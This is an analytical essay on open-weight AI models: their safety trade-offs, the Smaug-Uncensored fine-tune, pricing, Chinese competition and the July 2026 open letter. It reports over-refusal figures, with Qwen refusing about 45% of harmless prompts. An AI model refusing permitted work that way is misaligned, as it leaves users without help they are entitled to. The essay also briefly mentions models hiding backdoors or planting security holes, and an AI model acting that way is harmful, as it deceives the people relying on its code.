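Publishing a model's weights helps safety researchers. They can test the model as often as they like without asking the developer, examine its internal values as it runs, and return to exactly the same version years later. With a closed model, outsiders often have to rely on what the developer tells them. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that auditors can look for hidden problems, such as a tendency to plant security holes in code. AISI is worried about open-weight models, but it also needs weights for some of its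 safety research.

Model weights are hard to interpret, and they don't reveal what text the model learned from. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) gives the example of a model that uses the word "delve" too often. The cause may be formal Nigerian English in the training data, but outsiders can't confirm this without access to that data.

The comparison with open-source software is weaker here because outsiders can't correct a model in the same way. A programmer can read the source code, find the faulty line and send the project a fix that reaches everyone who updates. Weights are more like a compiled program, which runs but is hard to read. Outsiders can fine-tune a model, as Abacus.AI did to curb Kimi K3's longest bouts of reasoning, but they can't send Moonshot a small correction to merge into the original. When the developer publishes a new model, outsiders have to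 repeat the fine-tuning.

A bigger difference is who wants the fix. Nearly everyone who runs Linux wants its security holes fixed, but someone who wants to misuse a model prefers the unfixed version. Inspection is therefore a good argument for openness when the fault hurts the user, as with bias, errors or hidden backdoors, but a much weaker one when the user intends harm.

### Weights can't be recalled

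In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his main objection was that it is very hard to put guardrails on open-weight models or monitor their use, and that once the weights are out "they cannot be withdrawn." If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can ban users, add new filters or shut the model down. The developer of an open model can publish a safer version, but the old copies keep working.

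Anthropic sells closed models, so it gains if people distrust open ones. When the company warned about an AI-powered cyberattack in 2025, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused it of trying to get open-source models "regulated out of existence" (Fortune, 2025). But Amodei's basic point doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives. AISI, which sells no models, also describes the loss of control as permanent, and AI Frontiers, which argues for openness, concedes that dangerous models may be impossible to withdraw.

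Amodei is asking for mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, rather than a ban on open weights. He thinks those tests should settle whether open models are riskier.

One reply is that closed models are misused too. In September 2026 it emerged that someone had used Anthropic's Claude in ways that could support biological weapons work, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Keeping weights private therefore doesn't prevent misuse, but closed and open models aren't necessarily equally risky, because a closed developer can at least look for misuse. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* notes that AI companies know about attempted cyber and biological attacks from their own usage data. Developers don't have this data for open-weight models that people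 run on their own computers.

Closed weights can also leak. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) warned that people could obtain them through blackmail, bribery or theft, which would leave the most powerful models with rich companies and criminals. A secret theft would be worse than publication in one way, since defenders wouldn't get the model. But publication guarantees that attackers get the weights, while a theft might never happen, so stronger security is the better response to the risk of theft.

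The best reply is that defenders need access. A hospital or a small software company may not be able to send private code to an outside provider, and the developer of a closed model can refuse or cut off anyone. An open model lets these defenders search their own systems for flaws. AI Frontiers adds that safety doesn't depend on the model alone, because security companies can fix flaws and suppliers can control the materials needed for weapons.

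Amodei doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, one of his disagreements with the open letter that Nvidia, Microsoft and others signed that month. His main example is biology, where he argues that a capable enough model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while a defence would take years even in the best case. In cybersecurity, a defender who finds a flaw first can often fix it within days. The argument that broad access helps defenders is therefore much stronger for hacking than for biological weapons, and a single rule for all dangerous abilities would be a mistake.

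The two sides disagree less about policy than their rhetoric suggests. AI Frontiers would accept outside evaluations before release if they proved necessary. It disagrees with Amodei mainly about what to do when the evidence is unclear, and would allow release unless there were good evidence of an unacceptable risk. That rule is reasonable for most models but risky when the possible harm is enormous and nobody can take the model back.

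### Smaug-Uncensored

Reddy's own company has published Smaug-Uncensored, the Qwen fine-tune that doesn't refuse requests, and it shows both sides of the argument. In *Open-Source Generative AI*, the company gives three uses for the model: answering harmless requests that sound dangerous, mocking or criticising governments and well-known people, and discussing subjects that are censored for political reasons.

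| Test | Qwen3.8 27B | Smaug-Uncensored |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless but risky-looking prompts refused | 45.2% | 2.3% |
| Politically censored questions answered factually | 44.9% | 90.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 89.2 | 89.4 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 79.5 | 79.0 |

These are Abacus.AI's figures, and another language model graded the answers to the censored questions, so the 90.3% is less certain than it looks. Still, the changes are too large to dismiss. Qwen refused nearly half of the harmless prompts, and Abacus.AI almost eliminated these refusals without making the model noticeably worse at science or following instructions. This is a good example of the repair Reddy and Xu have in mind, and no outsider could have done it to a closed model without the developer's cooperation.

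But Abacus.AI removed more than the unnecessary refusals. It warns that the model keeps "no hard-line refusals," and that any product built on it for the public needs its own safety layer, separate software that checks requests and answers. A responsible company can add one, but someone who downloads the model to cause harm won't, and Abacus.AI can't make them.

The marginal risk of Smaug-Uncensored is probably small. It is a fairly small model, about as good at science as the Qwen model that anyone could already download, and other companies also sell unrestricted AI. Removing the restrictions from a model as capable as the best closed ones would be riskier, and people will soon be able to do that if Reddy is right about how quickly open models improve.

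## Competition, China and Reddy's view of particular models

The permanence that worries Amodei also helps make open weights attractive to businesses. Once a company has downloaded a model, the developer can't retire that copy or start charging more for it. Reddy told White that companies relying only on closed models let the provider set prices and terms of service, while companies with the weights can modify a model and run it on their own machines. She believes this prevents "dangerous monopolies" and cites the mobile app store as an example to avoid.

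The comparison exaggerates the power of the closed laboratories. Apple controls the main route to iPhone owners, so a developer who dislikes its commission can't easily reach them another way. Anthropic supplies only a component, and a business that dislikes its prices can send the same requests to OpenAI or Google after some work to adjust and retest its software. OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, offers hundreds of competing models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The more realistic danger is that three or four suppliers all raise their prices or impose similar terms. Open weights do protect against that by giving customers an alternative.

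### Are open models cheaper?

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. (Tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write.) Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI charges the same for its closed GPT-6.1 Sol, and that Claude Opus 5.5 costs twice as much.

Reddy told White that open AI would help people who can't afford to spend $1,000 a month on a provider's models. At these prices, a company spending $1,000 on Opus 5.5 would pay $500 for the same amount of text from Kimi K3.1 Pro. GPT-6.1 Sol, another closed model, would also cost $500, so the company could save just as much without switching to an open model.

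OpenAI may charge that little partly because open models exist. Tunguz, who writes about AI as an investor, argues that open models keep prices and profit margins competitive, and reports that OpenAI has halved the cost of running its models. But Google and Anthropic also push OpenAI's prices down, and we can't tell from a price list how much each rival contributes.

The savings are much larger on weaker models such as DeepSeek's, and companies are looking to spend less. Accenture recently told many employees to spend no more than $29 a month on Claude, according to *DeepSeek Dials Up the Pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic* (Wright, 2026). In October 2026 DeepSeek added to the pressure on both companies with DeepInfer, open-source software for running models.

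Public weights also let hosting companies compete to run the same model, which should stop the original developer from overcharging. Kimi K3's licence weakens that protection because any host with revenue above the $20 million threshold must first reach an agreement with Moonshot.

Few customers can run a model as large as Kimi K3 without a host. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* lists the model at 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. A company using chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each would need nine just to hold the 1.56-terabyte file. Qwen3.8 27B takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight and fits on one chip. Reddy's point about running models on your own machines is therefore a good one for small models, but for Kimi K3, independence usually means being able to change hosts.

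### Whittaker's objection

Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, told the AI Now Institute that open models don't challenge the concentration of power in AI. Developing and running them still takes huge amounts of data, labour and infrastructure. The biggest companies also keep their distribution networks, economies of scale and ability to set standards. She thinks people credit open-source AI with virtues that belong to open-source software.

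Kimi K3's launch illustrates the problem. Three days after unveiling the model, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Moonshot couldn't serve everyone who wanted to pay for one of the best models in the world. But the episode also helps Reddy's case. Chang (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* that Moonshot released the weights on 27 July. Companies with spare computers could then run the model themselves. This gave customers a wider choice of whose computing power to use, though it didn't increase the total supply.

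Whittaker accepts that open models have practical uses. A factory can use one to keep confidential data on its own premises, for example, and Signal uses a small open model that runs entirely on the phone to find faces in photos so that people can blur them. Her objection therefore does little to weaken Reddy's argument about dependence. It is much stronger against the claim that open weights prevent monopoly, because a company could dominate chips or cloud computing even if every model were free.

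A company can also lose its independence through the software around a model, which determines what an agent can remember, which files it can open and what it can do. Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, argues that power is moving to this software. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026) compares its users to farmers who own their tractors but depend on the manufacturer for the software. He advises developers to store an agent's memory in a portable format and to keep a second model ready.

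Abacus.AI sells this kind of software. Reddy told White that "the real magic is in the orchestration layer," which chooses between models, manages memory and connects agents to services such as Gmail and Salesforce. Abacus.AI's customers benefit from being able to change models easily. Leaving Abacus.AI could be harder, even for a customer using open-weight models, because the customer would still have to rebuild those connections and move whatever its agents had stored.

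### From Llama to Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi

Reddy's best-documented comment on a Meta model is her 2024 analysis of Llama 3's leaderboard position, which Bhavsar summarised. There is no reliable record of her commenting on the French company Mistral. By the time of White's interview, all the open models she named came from Chinese developers.

Much of the industry had moved in the same direction. Willison (2025) wrote in July that the best open-weight models now came from Chinese laboratories, and that Qwen, Moonshot and Z.ai had clearly beaten Mistral, Llama and Google's Gemma that month. American start-ups that would probably have built on Llama or Mistral in late 2024 were choosing Chinese models a year later, according to Recode China AI's *Chinese Open-Source LLMs Are Winning Silicon Valley*.

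Reddy advised businesses to try Kimi for agentic coding, DeepSeek for everyday work and Qwen as a base for fine-tuning. The advice about Kimi looked good in March 2026, when the American company Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, launched a flagship model built on Kimi's weights (Tunguz, 2026, *Cursor, Kimi & the Open Source Imperative*). By August, however, Kimi K3 was far behind GLM-5.3 at command-line work, and Moonshot, Kimi's developer, didn't fix that until October. A company that followed Reddy's advice without rechecking it would have spent part of the year using a weaker model for that work.

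The other two recommendations have lasted better. DeepSeek's very low cost per task suits routine work, where a business can tolerate a weaker model. Qwen comes in many sizes, so a developer can fine-tune the smallest model that does the job. In July 2025 alone, Alibaba released Qwen models with 30, 235 and 480 billion parameters. Abacus.AI has fine-tuned Qwen models since Smaug-72B.

Reddy also told businesses not to put all their eggs in one basket, "whether that basket is closed-source or open-source." Her three suggestions protect a customer if one developer falls behind or changes its licence, but they offer little protection against a political dispute because all three developers are Chinese.

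Meta is now a less obvious alternative. It still advertises Llama as open source and says it has been downloaded more than 1.2 billion times. But Meta's *Llama 4* page lists the newer Muse Spark and Muse Glimmer ahead of Llama 4 and Llama 3. Tunguz includes Muse Spark among the year's open releases, though Meta's own claims of openness are mainly about Llama.

Alibaba remains a major supplier of open weights. In late July 2026 it released Qwen 3.8 Max and the 27-billion-parameter model that Abacus.AI used for Smaug Mini. The newsletter Latent Space (2026) called the launch "a very nice win for open weights." Alibaba and Abacus.AI both keep their training data private, which is normal even among developers that publish weights. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes the release of training data and code as uncommon.

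### The argument about American decline

Reddy warned White that American laboratories would keep their models closed while Chinese ones published theirs, so developers around the world would build on Chinese models. Network effects would then make the Chinese ecosystem hard to leave, because tools and expertise gather around the most widely used models. She predicted that the United States would fall behind in AI, talent would move to China, American venture capital and stock markets would suffer, and the dollar would weaken as a reserve currency.

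The start of the chain is partly true. The leading American laboratories do keep their best models closed, but other American companies have published large models. In July 2026 Thinking Machines released Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. In *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) described their October survey of new releases with the line "Western open models strike back".

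There is good evidence that developers are building on Chinese models. In July, the top five models on OpenRouter by weekly token use were Chinese open-weight models from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai. Two of the three suppliers Reddy recommended were not among these companies. In October 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that Qwen led all open models in monthly downloads.

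These figures don't measure the whole market. OpenRouter attracts developers who like to compare models and prices, while a large company may buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. A download doesn't show that anyone used the model, and one developer may download the same file many times.

Reddy's figure for use inside China is wrong. In a June 2026 post she said that 1.5 billion people there use these models, but China's population is only about 1.4 billion. The China Internet Network Information Center, which publishes the official counts, put the number of people using any generative AI at 515 million in June 2025. That number has probably grown a lot since, but it would have had to nearly triple in a year to reach Reddy's. Half a billion users would have been enough to support her point, though the use of Chinese models within China is weak evidence of what developers elsewhere will choose.

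The step about network effects is the weakest, and it conflicts with Reddy's case for open weights. She recommends open models because businesses can switch between them. If switching is easy, a Chinese lead in downloads may not last. American start-ups moved from Llama and Mistral to Chinese models within about a year, and they could move again if an American laboratory released a better model. Reddy could reply that tools such as DeepInfer will make Chinese models harder to leave. That may happen, but developers can adapt open-source tools to run other models.

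Reddy offers no evidence for the final steps. Popular open models may well help Chinese laboratories recruit, but an American company that runs Qwen on American computers doesn't necessarily send Alibaba any money. Krikorian reports Mozilla's estimate that open models do about a third of the world's AI work and collect about 4% of the revenue. Per unit of work, that means closed models earn roughly twelve times as much:

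> (96% ÷ 67%) ÷ (4% ÷ 33%) ≈ 12

Open models do a third of the work, so Reddy is right that they matter. But if China's laboratories lead mainly in the part of the market that earns 4% of the money, it's hard to see how that lead would drain American capital markets, let alone weaken the dollar. The argument needs an account of how popularity among developers turns into income or political power.

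Reddy's use of Chinese models is consistent with her warning about them. She wants American laboratories to publish models good enough for companies like hers to build on. Until they do, Abacus.AI has commercial reasons to use the best ones available.

### Would open models scare off investors?

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, fears the opposite, that open weights will win and ruin the market for AI. In a post on X quoted by Scientific American, he warned that this might end in "full AI communism," which he called "a dystopian hellscape." The worry is that private investors won't pay to train expensive models if free ones soon match them. Governments would then have to fund AI and would end up controlling it.

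The strength of this objection depends on how long open models take to catch up. Suppose a closed laboratory spends $2 billion training a model and earns $500 million a month from it, after running costs, until an open model matches it, and nothing after that.

> profit = $500 million × lag in months − $2 billion

In this invented example, the laboratory makes $500 million if open models lag by five months but loses $500 million if they lag by three. So the faster open models catch up, as Reddy predicts they will, the more seriously she has to take Ball's objection.

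So far the evidence is against Ball. Income doesn't fall to zero when an open model catches up, because many customers stay and others pay for the next closed model. Mozilla estimates that closed models get about 96% of the revenue, even though open models do a third of the work. In July 2026 Tunguz reported that Anthropic was about to post its first profitable quarter. He thinks competition from open models speeds up innovation, and cites as an example Moonshot's new design for attention, the part of a model that relates pieces of text to one another.

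Even if selling access to models became unprofitable, governments wouldn't be the only ones with a reason to fund free models. Nvidia and cloud companies would have one too, because they sell the chips and rent out the computers that people use to run AI. This is a good answer to Ball's fear of state control, but it strengthens Whittaker's objection, since the companies funding open AI would be the ones that already own the infrastructure.

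### The July 2026 letter

These arguments became a public dispute on 24 July 2026, when 35 companies signed an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights too heavily. Huang shared it in his first post on X, and Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg posted their support. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists more than 250 signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon, Meta, Mistral, Google and OpenAI.

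Neither Anthropic nor Abacus.AI signed the letter. Anthropic's absence fits Amodei's objections to it. Abacus.AI's is more surprising, because the signatories make much the same case as Reddy about competition, control and American leadership. But many other companies didn't sign either, so its absence may not mean much.

The signatories ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets and tools, and to avoid premature restrictions on open models. They concede part of Whittaker's point with the first two requests, since these imply that free weights aren't enough without computing power and data. Several signatories sell computing power, so they have a financial interest in wider use of open models, just as Anthropic has one in closed models.

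OpenAI's signature doesn't mean it agrees with the others about regulation. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that both laboratories are warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. An OpenAI spokesperson said that progress in Chinese models was "not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a national framework to evaluate new models and manage their risks. The company hasn't explained how that framework would work. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, is among the critics who warn that extra scrutiny of open models could protect the largest companies from competition.

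OpenAI and Anthropic have also disagreed about regulation. In Massachusetts, Anthropic backed a bill that would require independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those requirements.

The sharpest disagreement is over distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The signatories defend it as a common and legitimate technique, and want targeted rules against unlawful copying. OpenAI has warned against it, and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said his agency regards Chinese distillation as intellectual property theft. The issue also matters for Ball's argument, because if Chinese laboratories can copy part of what American ones paid to develop, they can catch up sooner and at lower cost. But a broad ban could also cover open models whose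 developers had not copied anyone.

By October both governments were moving towards controls. Brand and Lambert report that China's commerce ministry proposed requiring companies to get approval before sharing frontier models abroad. They thought the alarm was overblown because the ministry would automatically approve open-source technology. In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security restricted DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement. Brand and Lambert say it isn't clear how the order applies to fine-tunes of DeepSeek's models. Abacus.AI's Smaug Flash is one such fine-tune, so the company may need an answer before it can sell the model to a federal agency.
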